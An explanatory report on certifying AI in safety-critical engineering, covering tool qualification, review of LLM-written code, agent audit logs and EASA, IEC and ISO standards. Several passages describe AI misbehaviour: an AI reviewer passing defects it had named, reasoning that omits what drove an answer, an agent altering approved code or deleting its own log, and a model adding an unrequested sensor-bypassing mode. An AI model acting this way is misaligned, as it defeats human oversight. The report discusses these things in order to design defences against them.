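The amount of evidence DO-330 requires depends on the software level and on what the tool could do wrong. *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification*, by the test-tool vendor LDRA, lists the tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5.

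| What the tool could do wrong | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team drops other work because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. A team can qualify a tool at TQL-5 without any evidence of how its developers made it, so black-box access may be enough for a language model that only looks for errors in code. A model that writes the code falls in the first row, where the requirements also cover the tool's development. In another paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that at TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tools used to build the tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, that could include much of its training software.

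IEC 61508 Part 3 sorts tools into three classes. T3 tools, such as compilers, can put errors into the software. T2 tools can miss errors but not introduce them, and T1 tools can do neither directly. According to EL-Sayed's *IEC 61508* (2024), a team using a T3 tool needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. LDRA's *Clarifying and fulfilling test tool qualification requirements* adds that for T2 and T3 tools, the team must assess how the tool could fail and take "appropriate" measures, which the standard does not describe.

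Under ISO 26262 Part 8, for road vehicles, a tool's confidence level depends on its possible effect on safety and the chance that someone will prevent or detect its errors. Levels range from TCL1 to TCL3, and TCL3 requires the most justification. A team can justify relying on a tool by testing it, assessing its development process, showing that its developers followed a safety standard, or citing a record of successful use. For a language model, a record of use is weak evidence if the supplier has since replaced the version that was used.

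### Requirements, safety analyses and simulations

Class T1 includes text editors and tools that help write requirements, as long as they don't generate code. A language model that drafts safety requirements could therefore count as T1 and need no qualification or risk analysis, even though a wrong requirement can make every later test misleading. EL-Sayed criticises the standard for treating tools this way when their errors can affect safety indirectly. The third edition, still a draft when EL-Sayed described it, limits the exemption to tools whose errors matter little compared with human errors. In aviation, a tool may already need qualification if nobody verifies the requirements it produces. ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-related products, reports that the draft standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

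Researchers want to automate much of this paperwork. *AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) uses language models to help trace data across aviation rules. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes using them to draft failure analyses and link requirements to evidence under ISO 26262. It treats the risk of invented content as unacceptable without safeguards, so it ties the drafts to a database of known links. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) checks generated designs against ISO 26262 rules before the code is deployed.

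Such checks are better at finding false statements than omissions. An engineer can follow a trace link and see that it leads nowhere. But a failure analysis that omits a stuck valve looks complete, so a reviewer has to think of the valve independently. One way is to list possible failures before reading the model's draft.

AI can also stand in for a simulation. Suppose a pump maker's stress simulation takes six hours per design, and a neural network trained on its results takes a second. If an engineer uses the network to choose among 10,000 shapes and then simulates the chosen one in full, the simulation checks the network's prediction for that shape. But if the engineer uses the network to show that all 10,000 shapes are safe, simulating them all as a check would take nearly seven years, so the network needs its own operational domain and test evidence, like the casting classifier.

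### A language model drafts control code

Suppose the foundry asks a language model to write 400 lines of code for the arm that removes rejected castings. One requirement is that the belt stops if the arm has not fully extended within half a second *or* if a sensor still detects the casting. The model writes "and" instead of "or". If the arm extends but the casting slips past it, the belt keeps moving and carries a cracked housing to the packing area.

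One option is to check all the code. An engineer who did not prompt the model traces the requirements to the code and back. This might also reveal that the model added an unrequested maintenance mode that ignores the sensor. Another engineer writes tests from the requirements: one where only the arm is late, one where only the sensor still detects the casting, and one where neither happens. In the first two, the belt should stop but keeps moving, which exposes the error. The assessor receives the same evidence as for code written by a person, and the safety case does not depend on the language model.

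The checks must be independent of the code the model wrote. If the same model writes the tests by reading that code, the tests may accept as correct that the belt keeps moving when only one fault occurs.

The other option is to skip these checks and qualify the language model. Under IEC 61508 it would be a T3 tool, but it has no specification that defines the right output for every request, as the definition of a programming language does for a compiler. The foundry could try to establish an error rate instead. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one program in a thousand contains an error, the foundry would need 2,995 representative programs with no errors, and experts to check them all. This would be far more work than reviewing 400 lines, and would still not provide the supplier's development evidence.

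Checking the output is therefore currently the only realistic option for a general-purpose language model. Teams can automate some of the checks by running a qualified tool on the unqualified tool's output, but only for the properties the qualified tool covers. The draft Annex 22 would exclude language models from critical uses in medicines manufacturing.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

This option depends on people noticing mistakes in code they did not write, and the evidence is discouraging. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements in a program about what must be true at that point. They judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were similarly confident in both cases. If a model wrote 100 assertions and ten were wrong, a reviewer judging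 at these rates would accept about 67 correct ones and five wrong ones. The share of errors would fall only from 10% to 7%, and the reviewer would reject about 23 correct assertions.

Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code can make them look at it for longer, but not necessarily more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of which was labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer when it was complex, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The researchers did not measure how many faults the participants found.

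Tests help, but incomplete tests can miss errors. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors* (2026) put code from three older language models into open-source projects and found that code could pass a project's tests and still be wrong. In regulated work, engineers write tests from each requirement and measure coverage, which should catch more of these errors. None of these studies tested a full DO-178C or IEC 61508 process, so they are stronger evidence of weaknesses in quick reviews than in formal ones.

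A second AI model could provide extra review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, but its detection rate for bugs that break a professional convention ranged from 0% to 100%. One such bug made aircraft maintenance due only after the aircraft had reached its limits on both flying hours and flight cycles, when it should have been due after either. The foundry's belt has the same kind of error, and a reviewer needs the written requirement to recognise it.

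AI comments don't necessarily make human reviewers better either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

The volume of AI-written code makes auditing harder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper also found that code output had risen in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line had fallen. The drop in comments could mean that the code was better or that reviewers had stopped reading closely.

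Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people as well as the code. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, development and any release that depended on the work would stop until they could. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail such an audit, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. Nobody has yet shown that such audits prevent faults, but the foundry could easily ask the engineer who approved the arm's code to explain under what conditions the belt stops.

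### Does written reasoning show what drove an answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an investigator will naturally look there to find out why a model gave a particular answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how far this text can be trusted. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but the experiment shows that fluent reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer.

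A model's written findings can also conflict with its verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of plausible but wrong software changes. In 163 reviews the model named a specific functional concern but passed the change anyway, and in 106 it raised no concern. At its high-effort setting, one model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong changes and named the actual defect in 16 of them. It may have noticed the problem and decided that the task did not require a fix. An auditor who checks only whether the AI reviewer approved the code would miss these warnings.

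Priyadershi and colleagues found a related problem in the driving system they tested. It had "silent failures", in which the planned path shifted but the written reasons did not change. Seth and Sankarapu cite similar evidence from an experiment that probed a model's internals. The probes showed that the model's tendency to refuse a harmful request dropped sharply during its reasoning, before it began its answer, but this drop was not visible in the output.

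Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can suggest what to test. Suppose the reasoning cites the safety requirement, but the investigator suspects that the model copied the "and" from an old program in the same folder. The investigator can run the request 20 times with the old program in the folder and 20 times without it. If the error appears 15 times with the program and never without it, the program is very probably the cause, whatever the reasoning contains.

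### What an agent's audit trail must hold

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools, for instance to read files, run tests or change code. An investigator can recompute a frozen classifier's score from a stored image, but may not be able to repeat an agent's run, because the agent may give different answers to the same request and the files and websites it used may have changed. The log therefore has to record the whole run.

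| Record | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Prompts, standing instructions and every document the agent read | Whether a person asked for the change or the agent took the idea from a file |
| Exact model version and settings | Whether it was the version the company had assessed |
| Each tool call, with its time, inputs and result | What the agent did, as opposed to what it reported |
| Hashes of files before and after each change | Which version of the code the agent produced |
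| Blocked or failed actions | Whether it tried to get around a restriction |
| Approvals: who gave them, when, and for which version | Whether a person saw the code that went into use |

Prompts are useful to reviewers too. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, 14 of the 32 participants used the recorded prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

The approval record needs to include the hash of the approved version. Otherwise an agent could change a line after the engineer had approved the code, and the log would still show an approval. If the record shows that an engineer approved 400 lines after 20 seconds, that suggests the review was not careful. The log should be stored where the agent cannot write to it, since an agent with access to every file on a computer could alter or delete the record of its own actions.

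A session of a million English words takes up about 6 megabytes, less than one of the foundry's X-ray images, so storage is not much of an obstacle. Confidentiality is harder. Prompts may contain a customer's drawings or an employee's personal data, so the company has to restrict who can read the log.

### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

Suppliers often replace language models, but safety standards are written for tools that stay the same. EL-Sayed reports that IEC 61508 requires qualification of each new version of a support tool. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, DO-330 lets a team reuse an earlier qualification only if the tool, its qualification level and data, its requirements and its operating environment are all unchanged. If the tool has changed, the team analyses what the change affects and requalifies that part. This is difficult even for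 conventional software. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that checks code mathematically, warns that each release that changes the program's abilities may need requalification. With a language model, the team may be unable to limit the analysis to one part, because retraining can alter any of the model's answers.

The effect on the foundry depends on how it used the model. If engineers fully checked the arm's code, that code remains as well supported as before, and they can use the new version to write the next program as long as they fully check that program too. If the foundry had instead relied on the language model being qualified, it could not use the new version until it had qualified that version. If qualification took four months and the supplier retired each version after six, the foundry could use each version for only two months.

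An investigator loses more when a model is withdrawn, because they can no longer run the request with and without the old program. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that outside evaluators need continued access to the same version to replicate earlier results. A company can protect itself with a contract that fixes the version, requires notice before any change and guarantees access for investigations after the model is retired. It can also run a model with published parameters on its own computers and record the file's hash.

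If the model is part of the product, production can also stop when the supplier withdraws it. A casting classifier that runs on the supplier's server stops working when the supplier switches it off. The foundry then needs enough trained people to inspect castings by eye, or a second classifier that it has already assessed.

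## What do aviation regulators ask to inspect?

A company that wants to put a neural network in an aircraft has to convince a regulator, whereas a foundry can decide for itself how much evidence it wants before buying a classifier. EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 (March 2024), describes what the agency expects to see. The paper is guidance rather than law and covers only frozen models. It consists largely of objectives that state what "the applicant", the company seeking approval, should do. Its worked examples include finding damage in X-ray images, a task similar to the casting classifier's, and a visual landing guidance system from the Swiss company Daedalean, which uses a camera to help a pilot land.

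Every applicant must fully analyse safety, security and ethics. The rest of the guidance covers how the company built the AI, how people work with it, and how other safeguards limit the remaining risk. How much of the rest an applicant must do depends on the AI's authority and the harm its failure could cause.

### Authority and criticality

EASA ranks authority on a scale from 0 to 3, with sublevels. The landing examples here are illustrations.

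| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background, with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision | Sorts stored camera images |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Recommends breaking off the approach |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work, which a person oversees and can override | Controls speed while the pilot steers |
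| 2B | Pursues a shared goal and can redivide the work with the person in real time | Takes over steering when the pilot has to deal with a fault |
| 3A | Decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely | Lands the aircraft while someone on the ground watches |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Lands the aircraft with nobody watching |

Regulators require applicants to show more as the AI system is given more authority. At Level 2B, for example, the applicant also has to show that the system can communicate with the pilot well enough for both to work from the same understanding of the situation.

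Criticality is a separate scale, the same A to E that DO-178C uses for airborne software. A display that only outlines the runway has little authority, but its failure could be very serious if a wrong outline could lead a pilot to land on a taxiway. Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only up to Level C. It will accept unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at Level D. EASA says this is because there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the harder objectives at higher levels.

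### The operational domain of the learned part

EASA requires two descriptions of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) covers the learned part in finer detail. Applicants have to trace each ODD parameter to the corresponding OD parameter, where one exists. The terms can confuse people from other industries because, as Werner and colleagues point out, carmakers use "ODD" for the whole system.

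The description also has to show which conditions occur together. Suppose the landing system works over the last 4 km to the runway, on a normal 3-degree approach path. The aircraft is then about 210 metres up at 4 km and 52 metres up at 1 km. If the developers listed only "distance 0 to 4 km" and "height 0 to 210 m", the domain would include an aircraft 210 metres up and 500 metres away, which is far too steep to land. They might waste effort collecting images from such positions, or claim to cover the domain with images that no real approach produces.

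*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous blog post on EASA's newer draft, reports that EASA calls this pair of descriptions a "proxy" for traceability. Reviewers cannot trace a learned component's output to a line of code and its requirement, but they can check that the input was within the declared conditions. This check is much weaker than tracing because a component can still fail within those conditions, as the casting classifier did when it missed the crack in the housing.

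### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of a conventional system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, and up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's version for learned components is a W because developers verify the model twice, first after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

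| Step | What the developers do | What an inspector could examine for the landing system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Derive requirements for the learned part and its data; define the ODD | The link from "usable in light rain" to the number of rainy images needed |
| 2. Data management | Collect, label and prepare the data; separate training, validation and test sets | Coverage of runways, weather and light; checks for the same approach in two sets |
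| 3. Planning the learning | Choose the type of model, training method and performance measures | The reasons for each choice |
| 4. Training | Train the model and check it on validation data | The log of training runs |
| 5. Verifying the learning | Test the trained model's performance, stability and robustness | Results on unseen approaches, with a limit on the likely error |
| 6. Implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | Differences between the two versions' outputs |
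| 7. Verifying the converted model | Test it on that computer and integrate it with other parts | Accuracy and response time on the real hardware |
| 8. Independent check of data and learning | Confirm that the team managed the data and training as planned | The reviewer's findings on labels and data sets |
| 9. Verifying the requirements | Show that the learned part meets each requirement from step 1 | A test result for every requirement |

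Many of these records also appear in AMLAS. Learning assurance covers the whole process, and EASA's definition requires "an adequate level of confidence" rather than certainty. The finished component must also perform as specified, work on new data and be robust.

### How one requirement leads to evidence

Suppose the landing system has to find the runway in at least 95% of the frames from its camera. In step 5, the developers test it on 10,000 frames it has never seen, and it misses the runway in 2% of them. One of EASA's objectives calls for a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model could do on new data. For a frozen model and fresh test data, a simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability of at least 1 − δ,

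true miss rate ≤ measured miss rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* )

where *n* is the number of independent test cases. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 10,000 independent frames, the square root comes to 0.012, so the true miss rate is at most 3.2% and the system meets the requirement.

But successive frames of the same approach look almost identical. If the 10,000 frames came from 100 approaches, with 100 frames each, only the approaches are independent cases, so *n* is 100. The square root is then 0.12, and the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. The developers would need about 1,665 approaches to bring the margin down to three percentage points. More precise formulas may require fewer, but an inspector who counted only the images would overlook the problem. The approaches also have to represent the ODD, and no formula can establish that they do.

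*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test can show that a network is correct for every input. This is a higher standard than EASA's definition, which calls for adequate confidence in a specified level of performance. The argument is still a good reason to add robustness tests and, where possible, formal proofs.

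Proving that a neural network is correct is most practical when engineers already have the right answers. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, looks up its advice in tables too large for current certified aircraft computers to store easily. Werner and colleagues describe Safety Net, a hybrid design that uses neural networks to shrink the tables while keeping the stored data correct. Proof is harder for a network that interprets photographs of runways, because no table gives the right answer for every possible photograph.

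### Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators

EASA defines AI explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an application produces its results. It distinguishes the people who develop, approve or investigate a system from those who use it in operation.

The first group needs to find the model's limits, expose bias in the model and its data, and establish how inputs cause outputs. Under the objectives for this group, the applicant lists everyone other than the end users who needs explanations and what each of them needs, then documents the methods that will meet those needs.

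The remaining objectives for this group are mostly about what the system can measure and store. The system should indicate its confidence in an output, and monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD and its outputs within the expected limits. It should also record the monitoring results and the other data investigators need to reconstruct what the system did and how the crew responded. The landing system, for instance, might store the camera frames, the runway position it calculated, its confidence and any warning it displayed.

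An inspector can test monitoring functions, such as confidence estimates, without understanding the network. If the system reports 99% confidence for each of 1,000 frames, it should be wrong in about ten. If it is wrong in 80, the confidence figure is misleading. Much of what EASA calls explainability is closer to monitoring and logging than to SHAP or heat maps, and is easier to check.

The causes of a network's behavior are harder to establish. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a method that breaks a network's internal values into "atoms" and separates those that represent the scene's content from those that represent its style. Developers would show that the network relies mostly on content. In flight, a monitor would report which of the expected content atoms did not respond, whereas ordinary monitors report only that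 an image is unusual.

This would give a certifier something specific to examine, but the method isn't ready for certification. Its developers still have to specify which atoms should count as content, check whether their list covers the task, and test whether retraining the network changes the atoms. The last check matters because the features ranked most important can differ between equally accurate models, as Caraker and colleagues found.

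### Explanations for pilots and controllers

Pilots and air traffic controllers have much less time and a different purpose. They need to anticipate what the system will do, understand its decisions and know when to trust it. The next table paraphrases EASA's main objectives for them and gives invented examples.

| What the applicant should do | Landing example |
|---|---|
| Decide what explanation each output needs | The runway outline needs none while confidence is high |
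| Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | "Runway partly hidden", rather than a heat map |
| Make them useful for judging the system's decision or action | Show which part of the runway the system cannot see |
| Match the detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise | One line during the approach, more during training |
| Choose the right moment | Warn while there is still time to break off the approach |
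| Let users ask for more | Show the confidence figure on request |
| Ensure that the explanation is valid | Check that the message appears when something really hides the runway |
| Warn of unsafe operating conditions and train users to respond | Practise what to do when the camera ices over |

The validity objective is probably the hardest to meet with current explanation methods. Adebayo and colleagues found that a heat map can look right without reflecting what the network learned. A short message based on a measured condition is easier to test, because a developer can cover part of the runway in 500 images and count how often the message appears.

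Where an applicant cannot fully meet these objectives, it may have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as monitors and backups.

### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA has since published two more documents. The first, *NPA 2025-07*, is a Notice of Proposed Amendment, a draft on which EASA invites comments. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. The second is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) describes as the last issue planned under its current AI roadmap.

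| | NPA 2025-07 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 10 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Purpose | Proposed specifications, with ways to comply and guidance | Guidance that prepares for later rules |
| Authority | Levels 1 and 2 | Adds Level 3 |
| Techniques | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Adds reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge |
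| Comments closed | March 2026 | 12 August 2026 |

EASA originally planned a binding set of rules called "Part AI". According to EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), the record of a meeting with national authorities, it dropped this plan in favour of detailed specifications, which it calls a "soft law approach", because they are more flexible. The NPA is general and does not yet connect its specifications to the rules for particular kinds of aviation. A second proposal will do that. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet published the second proposal or its responses to comments on the first, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

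Ideas in Issue 03 would change what inspectors examine. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate system replaces the human supervisor. An inspector of delegated oversight would have to assess both systems and find out whether the second could miss the same problems as the first.

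The post also describes a "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that an AI system makes flying safer overall, an EASA board could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 02 had ruled out reductions for items inside the learned part. The change is reasonable in principle, since a landing aid that prevents many accidents could be worth having even if it sometimes fails. But the applicant would have to justify producing less evidence about the system itself by estimating accidents that did not happen.

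### Objections and EASA's replies

Werner and colleagues criticise EASA for setting objectives without specifying tools and methods for meeting them. For example, a developer must define an ODD but has little guidance on how to derive it from the system's operating conditions. They acknowledge that their own framework fills this gap for only some of the objectives and cannot support a complete safety case.

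Issue 02 acknowledges that current technology may fall short of some objectives. EASA says it will add methods as research and standards progress, and that limits on criticality will maintain safety in the meantime. This answer is fair for low-criticality systems but less helpful to the first applicants, who have to propose a method without knowing whether EASA will accept it.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raises a more basic objection in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the NPA. It argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation, and it wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. In the same article, EASA emphasises its limits on criticality, its ban on learning during operation, and the traceable records that organisations would have to keep.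 These measures make systems easier to control and audit, but they don't resolve the objection to black boxes, because a frozen, well-documented network can still be one. Level 2 also allows AI to make some decisions under human oversight, which the association would not accept.

At the November 2025 meeting, Spain's national authority was concerned about the effect on authorities' workforces and the need to train inspectors for AI. EASA replied that it was currently focusing on design, not on the national authorities, but that later extensions might require training. Cyprus feared that the rules could be out of date by 2027. EASA said it was trying to speed up the process and was already issuing special conditions, which are requirements for features that existing rules do not cover. It later advised authorities in Asia and the Pacific to ask what expertise and audit access they need, and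 which evidence they can review themselves.

### A standard for the missing methods

Two industry bodies, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, are writing a standard that could supply many of the missing methods. SAE calls it ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. Members had sent about 1,800 comments in a first ballot, and a second was due in March 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

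The August 2025 draft covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning. For aircraft, its limit is Level C, the same as in Issue 02. Air traffic systems are rated on separate scales, and there the draft's limit is one level more critical than Issue 02's. A supplier of air traffic software could therefore comply fully with the standard and still have its application refused, unless EASA or the committee changes its limit.

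The draft also leaves out human factors and information security, which the group plans to assess in separate reports. It could help a developer produce evidence for the W-shaped process, but without human factors it would not show how to explain an output to a pilot.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, such as starting with lower-risk uses and building on industry standards. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA and EASA therefore start from similar positions on learned AI. But the FAA has no equivalent of EASA's long list of objectives, so an applicant in Europe can find out in much more detail what the regulator may want to inspect.

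The delay to ARP6983 matters more in the United States because the FAA relies on industry standards. Until the standard exists, applicants have to agree more of the evidence with the agency case by case. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA announced regular leadership reviews of certification routes and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). These reviews could help them avoid asking for different evidence about the same component.

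### The first approvals

No approval under EASA's framework has yet been publicly reported. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first use would probably be warning pilots that they may overrun the runway, followed by detecting other aircraft, both within 12 months.

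Ryan's report from EASA's AI conference in September 2026 describes ten finalists in a competition for AI systems, including a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options, but mentions no certified product. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at the higher Levels 2 and 3A before 2035, and the first at Level 3B in 2050.

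## What do standards for road vehicles, railways and nuclear plants ask for?

Makers of cars, trains and reactor controls work mainly from functional safety standards written for conventional electronics, and committees are now adding material on AI to them. These industries have no equivalent of EASA's list of objectives for learned components. Anyone who claims to conform to a standard must follow its normative clauses, but its informative parts are only advice. Conforming is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

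### IEC 61508 and the documents that extend it to AI

Many of these standards, including ISO 26262 for cars, derive from IEC 61508. It limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously at each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs). If the function has to act no more than once a year, as an emergency shutdown might, the limit is a probability of dangerous failure per demand. Otherwise, it is a rate per hour. The last column applies the earlier formula for failure-free trials, at 95% confidence, to the highest probability or rate allowed at each level.

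| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free test demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 |

A miss rate just under one in a thousand would fall within the SIL 3 range for a function needed once a year, but the casting classifier is needed far more often. If one casting in a thousand is cracked and the station handles 60 an hour, the classifier checks a cracked casting about every 17 hours and misses one about every 17,000 hours. That is 6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, six times the upper limit for SIL 1. Even if the classifier met the limit, its developer would also have to follow the prescribed methods for avoiding design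 mistakes.

Part 3 of the standard lists those methods in a normative annex, where "artificial intelligence – fault correction" is not recommended at SIL 2 and above. This entry concerns software that uses AI to correct faults while it runs, which a crack detector does not do. It is not a ban on AI, though people sometimes cite it as one. A developer may use a method that the standard does not recommend if they can justify the choice to the assessor.

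ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), deals with AI directly. It classifies AI by how it is used and how well existing methods can assure it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | The classifier alone decides which housings go into pumps |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A model warns that the X-ray tube is wearing out |
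| B1 and B2 | Used only during development, with the same distinction about decisions | A language model helps write the code that stops the belt |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it | A model speeds up the belt, so the emergency stop has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept separate from it | A model plans deliveries |

The technology then falls into one of three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology entirely under existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II technology, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods. The casting classifier probably belongs in Class II, because its code is ordinary software but its labels and training need evidence that IEC 61508 does not require. The report also lists a lack of transparency and explainability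 as a risk factor, alongside others such as the complexity of the surroundings.

TR 5469 is only informative, according to the certification company Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, and is the basis for a later series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 of the series will contain requirements to be used with existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. The series was still in development in 2026, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April that year, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until Part 1 is published, an assessor has no finished set of AI requirements to apply under IEC 61508 and has to agree the extra evidence with each developer.

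### Three standards for one car

Carmakers use three documents for the same problem, each covering a different cause of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although every part works as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors by AI components and draws on the other two.

The 2018 Uber crash shows why one standard was not enough. The driving system reported no faults during the trip, so an analysis limited to failed parts would have found little. The rule that discarded an object's earlier positions and the one-second suppression of braking both worked as their designers intended. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. ISO/PAS 8800 would apply if the system failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian because its training data included too few people pushing bicycles,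 but investigators did not establish that cause.

ISO 21448 gives the most direct advice on explanation. Fresz and colleagues report that it recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that decisions rest on relevant data instead of artefacts. A team can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion when it validates the model. Heat maps are weak evidence of what a network relies on, so a better criterion would state an experiment and a limit. For example, it could require that painting over the mould number change no more than one decision in a thousand.

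ISO/PAS 8800 names explainability as a safety-related property in Annex D. The annex is informative, so an assessor can ask how the developer considered explainability but cannot insist on a heat map or a SHAP ranking. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, whose 19 criteria draw on the standard's binding clauses, Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis that identifies the AI component's errors, faults and insufficiencies. Other clauses cover the completeness of data sets, links from each data set to its requirements, and updates to the safety case after the car is on the road.

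| Provision | Standing | What a developer has to do about explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 on interpretability | Recommendation | Consider analysing what the model's decisions rest on |
| ISO/PAS 8800, Clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 | Normative | Identify what could go wrong in the AI component, by any suitable method |
| ISO/PAS 8800, Annex D | Informative | Consider explainability among other properties |

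A PAS, or publicly available specification, also needs less agreement than a full ISO standard. ISO reviews it after three years and must convert it into another type of ISO document or withdraw it within six. Carmakers are therefore building their processes around a text that may change by the end of the decade.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres assessment on the safety case, an argument and its evidence that someone independent has to examine. The standard consists largely of topics that the safety case has to address, including how the team chose its training data and what happens when an object looks like nothing in that data. It sets no minimum test mileage or maximum crash rate.

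The prompts have four grades. A developer must address the mandatory prompts in every case. It can depart from a required prompt only if the prompt does not fit the product, such as a prompt on machine learning for a vehicle that uses none. It needs a good reason to skip a highly recommended prompt and can ignore a recommended one. This makes omissions visible, but two competent assessors can still disagree about whether an argument is good enough because the standard has no numerical criterion for deciding.

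### The UN rules on automated driving

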